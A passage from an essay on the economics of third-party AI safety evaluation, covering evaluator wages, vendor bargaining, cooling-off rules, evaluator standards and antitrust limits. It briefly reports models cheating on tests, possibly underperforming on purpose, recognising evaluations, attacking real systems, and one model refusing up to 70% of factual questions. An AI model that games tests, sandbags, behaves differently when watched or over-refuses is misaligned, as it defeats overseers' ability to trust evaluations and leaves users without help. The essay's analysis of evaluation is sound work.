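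Vendors that charge fees can try to pass higher wages on to their clients. Apollo Research generally asks clients to pay fair market value for its work, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). METR charges developers nothing, so its donors pay for any rise in wages. OpenAI can therefore bid up the pay of METR's researchers without paying more for METR's assessments.

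### Whether developers can hold wages down

The few-buyer formula applies better to wages than to vendors' fees. With four equal developers and a supply elasticity of 2, the last evaluator hired would be worth 12.5% more to a developer than the evaluator is paid. If evaluators could easily work elsewhere and the elasticity were 10, the gap would be only 2.5%. Developers therefore have little power over wages when evaluators have other employers to choose from.

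Many evaluators could work for plenty of other employers. METR's advertisement for a cloud engineer requires at least eight years' experience with cloud systems and lists familiarity with AI safety only as "nice to have". Someone with those skills could work for a bank or an online retailer. Researchers skilled in machine learning also have many options, though fewer employers would pay them specifically for knowing how to test a model for deception.

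Other skills are useful to fewer employers. Suppose an evaluator could earn $400,000 at many companies, but knows OpenAI's internal tools well enough to be worth $450,000 there. OpenAI has to pay about $400,000 to keep the evaluator, and the two can bargain only over the remaining $50,000. Similarly, a government security clearance makes an evaluator more valuable to the few employers that do classified work, but the evaluator can still take an ordinary job.

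Developers can also use contracts to limit where their staff can work next. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies were using very high pay and strict noncompete agreements to keep their top researchers. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and METR are based, doesn't enforce most noncompetes, so these agreements probably matter more in London.

The formula also assumes that everyone gets the same rate, but METR is willing to pay exceptional people well above its pay range. Individual bargaining is a better model for them, and in that model an outside offer greatly strengthens their position.

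A developer can therefore have a lot of bargaining power over a testing firm but fairly little when it hires evaluators. OpenAI can decide which records Apollo sees, but it still has to outbid many other companies for an Apollo researcher. A vendor may also be able to keep people like Benton for less than a developer would pay them, because they want to work for an independent organisation.

### Hiring the staff instead of buying the firm

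A developer that mainly wants a vendor's people can hire them without buying the vendor. Suppose A hires one of the vendor's four teams for 3, and this raises the value of A's in-house tests from 4 to 7. The price of an outside assessment by another of the vendor's teams then falls from 4 to (10 − 7 + 2) / 2 = 2.5. This saves A 1.5, so hiring the team is worthwhile if the team's other work for A is worth at least 1.5. That seems plausible for a company that runs most of its own tests.

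The vendor's owners wouldn't sell the whole firm for less than 16, and A's rivals might leave after a sale. Hiring one team avoids both problems, since the vendor stays independent and its other teams can keep working for the rivals. But the vendor's owners get nothing for the team they lose and then have to accept a lower price from A.

Hiring people gives a developer no more control over them than buying their firm would. Google paid more than $2 billion to hire Noam Shazeer and part of the team at his company, Character.ai. In June 2026, Shazeer announced that he was leaving for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). If Altman mainly wanted Cammarata's work, a job offer would have been far cheaper than $5 billion for Goodfire, but Cammarata had already left OpenAI once and could leave again.

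Embedded assessments make this kind of hiring easier. OpenAI will be able to watch six Apollo evaluators at work for four months and learn much more about them than it could from a job interview. There is no public evidence that it plans to recruit them. Apollo could ask OpenAI to promise not to, but that would limit the job options of Apollo's own employees and might raise competition law questions.

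### Cooling-off periods

An evaluator who hopes to work for OpenAI soon has a reason not to annoy it. One who has just left OpenAI may trust former colleagues too much, or still own its shares. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and the companies they audit, as in financial auditing.

Cooling-off rules would take capacity from a field that has very little. Suppose a vendor has 20 evaluators and hired four of them from Anthropic in the past year. With a one-year cooling-off period, it would lose a fifth of its staff for any test of Anthropic's models, including the people who know Anthropic's systems best. Those four could still test OpenAI's models, so the loss would be smaller for a vendor with several clients.

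Owning shares in a developer causes a similar problem. Apollo bars anyone with a financial interest in a developer from working on that developer's tests. Brundage and colleagues would let some shareholders who disclose their holdings take part in an audit, but not lead one. They note that former employees of private companies often can't sell their shares quickly. Anthropic's listing should eventually make it easier for its former staff to sell theirs.

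A cooling-off period after leaving a vendor would instead make it harder for developers to hire a vendor's team during a dispute, which would strengthen the vendor's position. The rule works partly like a noncompete agreement, and the evaluators bear much of the cost. If it keeps an evaluator out of a job that pays $100,000 a year more, a one-year wait costs that person $100,000. Some people would ask for higher pay before joining a vendor, and others would never join.

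Brundage and colleagues suggest that, where a long wait would be too restrictive, recent employees of a developer could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question, with someone else in charge. This seems a sensible compromise while the field is so small, though the lead auditor would have to know enough to notice a biased answer. They also propose training academics, who have many of the right technical skills and often no ties to developers. That would probably add more people than moving the same few specialists between vendors.

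### Automated evaluation

AI can already do part of an evaluator's work. During its 2025 tests of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that the review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. But METR expected that extending the method to more capable models would take considerable work.

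Evidence from 2026 suggests that automation has helped but has not ended the shortage of skilled evaluators. Longterm Wiki's *Scalable Eval Approaches* reports that Petri 2.0, an automated auditing tool released in January, reduced models' awareness of being tested by 47.3% by checking whether its scenarios were realistic. The same survey describes METR and Apollo as still severely short of capacity. METR plans to run more evaluations and run them faster, but it was still advertising for people to do this work.

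Models can also help write harder tests. METR removed finding new security flaws from its list of things AI might do one day, because AI can now do it. One frontier developer told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet, so EquiStamp wouldn't have to buy them. That could save a lot of money, but someone would have to make sure the model didn't attack real systems, as models did in Irregular's tests.

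Human judgement is hardest to replace when the model may be trying to mislead the tester. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and learn to recognise evaluations. An automated tester can run ten thousand conversations overnight, but a person still has to judge whether good behaviour in them is evidence of how the model behaves outside tests.

Automation could also change the price of a test. If it lets a vendor's only team serve both A and developer B, it has the same effect as adding a second team. The price A pays falls from 5.5 to 4, while the vendor's total income rises from 5.5 to 7.5. But developers can also automate their own tests. If that raises the value of A's in-house tests from 4 to 6, a vendor bargaining with A alone gets only 3 for a test.

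Vendors also need powerful models to automate their work, and the best ones belong to the developers they are testing. METR already relies on free tokens from these companies. If METR automated some of its researchers' work, it would have less trouble hiring but would need more tokens. That would make it more dependent on developers, because a company like Anthropic can limit METR's use of its models more easily than it can keep an unhappy researcher from joining METR.

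## Evaluators and developers setting terms jointly

A vendor that gets its tokens from Anthropic and its access from OpenAI can't easily tell either company that its terms are unacceptable. Several vendors making the same demand would be harder to ignore. In December 2025, a group of vendors published minimum conditions for their work. The developers have had their own association since 2023. Both groups want common standards for outside testing, but they disagree a lot about what those should be.

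### Countervailing power

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *American Capitalism* (1952) that power on one side of a market tends to produce power on the other. Large manufacturers gave shops a reason to form chains that could bargain with them, and large steel and car companies gave workers a reason to form strong unions. He thought this countervailing power could restrain big companies where competition was weak. He conceded that it fails when demand exceeds supply, because employers then find it easier to raise wages and pass on the cost than to resist.

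George Stigler, another economist, objected in 1954 that Galbraith had not explained why two powerful groups would pass their gains on to consumers rather than share them between themselves.

The running example shows how this could happen in AI testing. The assessment is worth 10 to developer A, in-house tests are worth 4 to A, and another job is worth 2 to the vendor. Suppose that letting the vendor publish without A's approval costs A 1, and that the vendor would give up this right for 0.5. The parties have 10 − 1 − 4 − 2 = 3 to share if the deal includes the right, and 10 − 4 − 2 − 0.5 = 3.5 if it doesn't. They do best to drop the right, even if it is worth far more than 0.5 to the public. A stronger vendor would still drop it, but would take a larger share of the 3.5.

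Stronger vendors therefore help the public only if they refuse to sell terms like this one.

### What the AI Evaluator Forum wants

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes the AI Evaluator Forum as an association of twelve organisations. Transluce says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the Forum. The Forum's standard, AEF-1, dates from 4 December 2025, and its authors include staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio.

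*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) summarises AEF-1 as covering access to models, pay that depends on results, and recusal. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) explains that evaluators should not test a company if they or their immediate family directly own its shares. The developer must not control the evaluator, financially or otherwise, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest.

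SecureBio has published how it applies the standard:

| Subject | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|
| Access | Requests a model close to its release form and a version without safeguards, and reports publicly if its access was insufficient |
| Payment | Sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but never accepts funding that depends on results |
| Disclosure | States in every public report whether it took funding, and discloses other conflicts |
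| Redaction | Lets developers identify confidential business information, but not remove results because they are unfavourable |

METR used the AEF-1 checklist for its *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026, and Transluce used the standard in a test of how models respond to people with mental health problems. Both early adopters helped write the standard, so their use of it is weak evidence that other vendors will accept it.

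In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum went further in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The letter's signatories want embedded evaluators to have the same access as a developer's own highly privileged employees. They would exclude evaluators that a frontier developer owns or governs, or that do other significant business with one. They also want protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.

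More than 100 people had signed when the Forum published the letter, and Transluce later put the number above 200. The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and senior people at Transluce, FAR.AI, METR and SecureBio. All signed in a personal capacity, so the letter doesn't commit any vendor to turning down work.

The Forum has announced no joint penalty for a developer that refuses these conditions. Each vendor decides for itself whether to go ahead, and can report what was missing if it does. Apollo Research, for example, went ahead with OpenAI's pilot on terms below its own standards.

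*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard also has gaps. The checklist covers people who work for the developer during the evaluation, but not those who have just left it or are discussing a job there. Scientific journals usually consider interests from the past several years (48 months at *PNAS*). One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, and METR could still answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR seems to have disclosed the talks anyway, since Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures as evidence. A vendor with less to lose from staying silent might not have disclosed them.

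Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 bars the developer under test from controlling the vendor but does not bar the developer's competitors, although vendors must disclose any shares a competitor holds in them. No disclosure rule can remove a vendor's fear that it will lose access to the next model if its report is harsh.

### How one vendor could undo a common floor

Suppose two identical vendors are idle, so competition pushes the fee down to the least they will accept. That minimum is 2 if a vendor keeps the right to publish and 2.5 if it gives up that right.

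| Offer | Value to A before the fee | Fee | A's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor keeps the right to publish | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Vendor gives up the right, readers don't notice | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Vendor gives up the right, readers trust the report less | 9 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

If readers don't notice the difference, developer A hires a vendor that gives up the right. A vendor that insists on keeping the right loses the job, so both vendors offer to give it up, although neither is better off than if both had insisted.

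If both vendors refuse to work without the right, A gains 7 from an assessment, which is still well above the 4 it would get from in-house testing. This common floor would therefore reduce A's gain by 0.5 without raising the vendors' fee. But a third, idle vendor that ignored the floor could win the contract by offering A terms worth 7.5. The other two would then have to match those terms or go without work.

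Vendors that charge nothing are probably more exposed to this kind of competition. They can't lower their fees, so the easiest thing to give up is some of their independence.

The defector could also be a new entrant. On the day the Forum published its letter, Anthropic announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models. That adoption work looks like the other commercial business the letter's signatories want to rule out. The partnership shows that a developer can bring in a new evaluator without the Forum's agreement, though it doesn't show that Accenture will be lenient.

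Kalkar and colleagues compare the danger to what happened with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and if one agency refused a top rating, a bank could go to another.

Readers could protect the floor by noticing who keeps to it. In the third row of the table, a report produced without the right to publish is worth 1 less to A because readers trust it less, so A prefers the vendor that insists on the right. Any discount above 0.5 would lead A to the same choice. A public checklist makes it easier for readers to see who keeps to the floor, which may be the most useful thing about AEF-1.

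The law could also set minimum standards that a defector can't undercut. From 2028, Illinois will require the auditors of large frontier developers to be competent and financially independent. A law California passed in September 2026 lets evaluators earn an official designation by demonstrating their expertise, independence and methods, but developers don't have to hire a designated evaluator. The European Commission's AI Office has published a workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

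### What the developers' association wants

Developers have an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its report on outside testing (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes three ways outside testers can help a developer. They can confirm that the developer's own tests were sound, test the model by different methods, or supply skills and staff the developer lacks.

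Developers could replace some of these services more easily than others. A developer can hire more biologists, but it can't hire staff to provide an independent check on its own reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum nevertheless accepts that a developer's own employees could sometimes carry out tests by different methods, if they are independent enough of the team that did the original work. If customers and regulators agreed, in-house testing would be worth more and vendors would have less bargaining power.

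The developers' report describes its members' practices and sets no minimum terms. It recommends outside testing "where appropriate" and would give testers only the information they need. The evaluators' letter takes a privileged employee's access as the default and lists exceptions. Developers would then have to justify each refusal, rather than leaving testers to justify each request.

The developers have some reason for caution, since vendors differ in how well they protect secrets. The association also complains that different vendors' results are hard to compare without technical standards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the company's recommendations, which it hopes will inform such standards. The developer, as the buyer, then helps define good work, although it also knows more than most outsiders about where tests go wrong.

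The Frontier Model Forum wants accreditation for testers and programmes to train more of them. These two measures could have opposite effects on the price. If A has only one suitable vendor, it pays 4. Training a second would lower the price to 2, but a strict accreditation rule that disqualified one of the two would raise it back to 4.

The association also wants a sustainable way to fund assessments. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pool the money and that the Frontier Model Forum help start the fund. Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory and bar developers and evaluators from managing the fund. An administrator would choose the evaluator, so a developer couldn't reward a lenient one with more work.

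The second design seems safer for the vendors' independence, but it could replace several paying customers with a single fund, which could hold fees down much as a monopsonist would. The design also wouldn't settle what access vendors get, because the developer would still control the model.

### Developers testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried a substitute for outside vendors. In August 2025 they published results from testing each other's released models with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, and OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy.

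OpenAI and Anthropic later came close to a further agreement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. A deal that was nearly reached can still affect a developer's negotiation with a testing vendor if the vendor believes the developers could revive it.

Suppose a test by developer B is worth 8 to A, and A has to do work costing 2 for B in return. The exchange would leave A with 6, compared with 4 from in-house testing. This better outside option lowers the price A pays for a vendor's assessment from 4 to (10 − 6 + 2) / 2 = 3, even though A never carries out the exchange.

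The staff of a rival developer are among the few people with the skills and computing power to do this work well, so a value of 8 may be reasonable for finding technical faults, but it is probably too high when A needs a credible public assessment. B may be lenient because A will soon be testing B's model, or B may exaggerate A's faults to win customers, and readers could have trouble telling which had happened.

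Where regulators or customers believe only outside tests, A's in-house tests are worth 1 to it and the vendor's price is 5.5. If readers distrust a rival's verdict so much that it is worth only 3 to A, exchanging tests with the rival leaves A with 3 − 2 = 1. A gets the same value from its own tests, so the vendor's price stays at 5.5.

Secrecy also limits the exchange. In the 2025 exercise, each company could test the other's models without seeing the other's training records. Neither is likely to let its closest competitor examine an unreleased model's internals, the kind of work Goodfire does. A developer preparing its own launch may also have no staff to spare when its rival needs a test. Mutual testing is therefore a better substitute for a red-teaming contract on a released model than for an embedded assessment.

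### Where antitrust law draws the line

A safety purpose doesn't exempt an agreement from American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat fixing prices or dividing up customers as illegal in itself, but they usually weigh the harms and benefits of a quality standard.

| Who agrees | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors | Publish minimum conditions that each vendor is free to adopt | Agree on fees, share out clients, or jointly refuse to work for a developer |
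| Developers | Publish technical standards or accreditation criteria that any qualified vendor can meet | Agree on what they will pay, or jointly shun a vendor that wrote a harsh report |

The closest precedent for the vendors may be the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would endanger the public by encouraging careless work, but the Court refused to accept the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Vendors that agreed on a minimum fee to protect the quality of red-teaming would face the same objection.

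A good cause and a powerful customer don't excuse a boycott either. In 1983 a group of lawyers in Washington stopped accepting new cases for poor defendants until the city, in effect their only customer for this work, raised their fees. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that this was illegal price-fixing, though Galbraith might have recognised it as countervailing power.

AEF-1 is legally much safer than either arrangement, because it sets no fees and each vendor can decide whether to follow it. A binding promise by all the members to turn down any developer that refused publication rights would make the floor most effective, but it would be riskier. It would be a joint refusal to deal, though a court might weigh its benefits because it isn't an agreement on price. Charging no fee might help METR argue that its testing isn't commerce, but that argument would be uncertain.

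Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators so that they don't become too close to one developer. This can cause trouble if the evaluators arrange the rotation themselves, because if Apollo and METR agreed which of them would evaluate OpenAI next, they would be dividing customers between them. That problem wouldn't arise if OpenAI adopted the same rotation on its own or a law required it.

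The rules for buyers are similar. In *Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar* (1948), the Supreme Court held that sugar refiners could not agree on the price they paid farmers for beets. Frontier developers that agreed on a maximum fee for an assessment would risk liability under the same rule, and so would developers that agreed not to hire each other's evaluators. The Justice Department sued Google, Apple and four other companies in 2010 over promises not to recruit one another's staff.

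The legal risk to developers became concrete in September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

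The suit concerns the pace of development, so it doesn't test whether developers may agree on standards for evaluation. Altman is probably right about much of that work. OpenAI and Anthropic can test each other's released models while each remains free to launch whenever it likes. Agreeing not to launch without each other's approval would be much harder to defend, because it could delay products customers want. Exchanging launch dates or prices along with test results would also add to the risk.

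### Shared tools

Shared software can reduce what a vendor has to build for a single client, without requiring anyone to agree on fees. AISI released Inspect, an open-source testing framework, in May 2024. A test in Inspect consists of a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to the model, and a method of scoring the results. Inspect includes code that connects to the main developers' public interfaces, so a tester can often run the same test on another company's model by changing the model's name.

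METR has a similar standard for describing a task's instructions, environment and scoring. PulseAugur's *METR releases standard for portable AI agent evaluation tasks* reports that the standard already covered more than 1,000 tasks and that AISI was among the organisations adopting it.

In the running example, tooling for A's private interface costs 3 and brings the vendor only 2.5, so the vendor doesn't build it. If ready-made software cuts the cost to 2, the vendor gains 0.5 and builds it, even though the tooling is still useless elsewhere. The two parties together then gain 3 instead of nothing.

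Shared tools can also make the vendor easier to replace. If an identical vendor is idle and the switching cost is 1, A pays 2.5. If a common interface halves the switching cost, the price falls to 2.25. If free software lets a second vendor enter a market that had only one, the price could fall from 4 to 2. A vendor might reasonably want common tools for routine work while keeping its best test questions private. SecureBio keeps some tasks private, which also lets it check whether a model has learned the shared ones.

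Shared methods should have a similar effect. In July 2026 a network of government institutes completed its first guidance on best practice in evaluation. AISI expects the guidance to make results easier to compare. Developers could then compare vendors more easily too, which would help good newcomers and reduce the advantage that established vendors get from their reputations.

Inspect can remove most of the adapter work for a benchmark that runs through a public interface, though an unfinished private interface may still need special code. It helps an evaluator working inside OpenAI much less, because that evaluator has to learn how the company stores its training records and get permission to open them.
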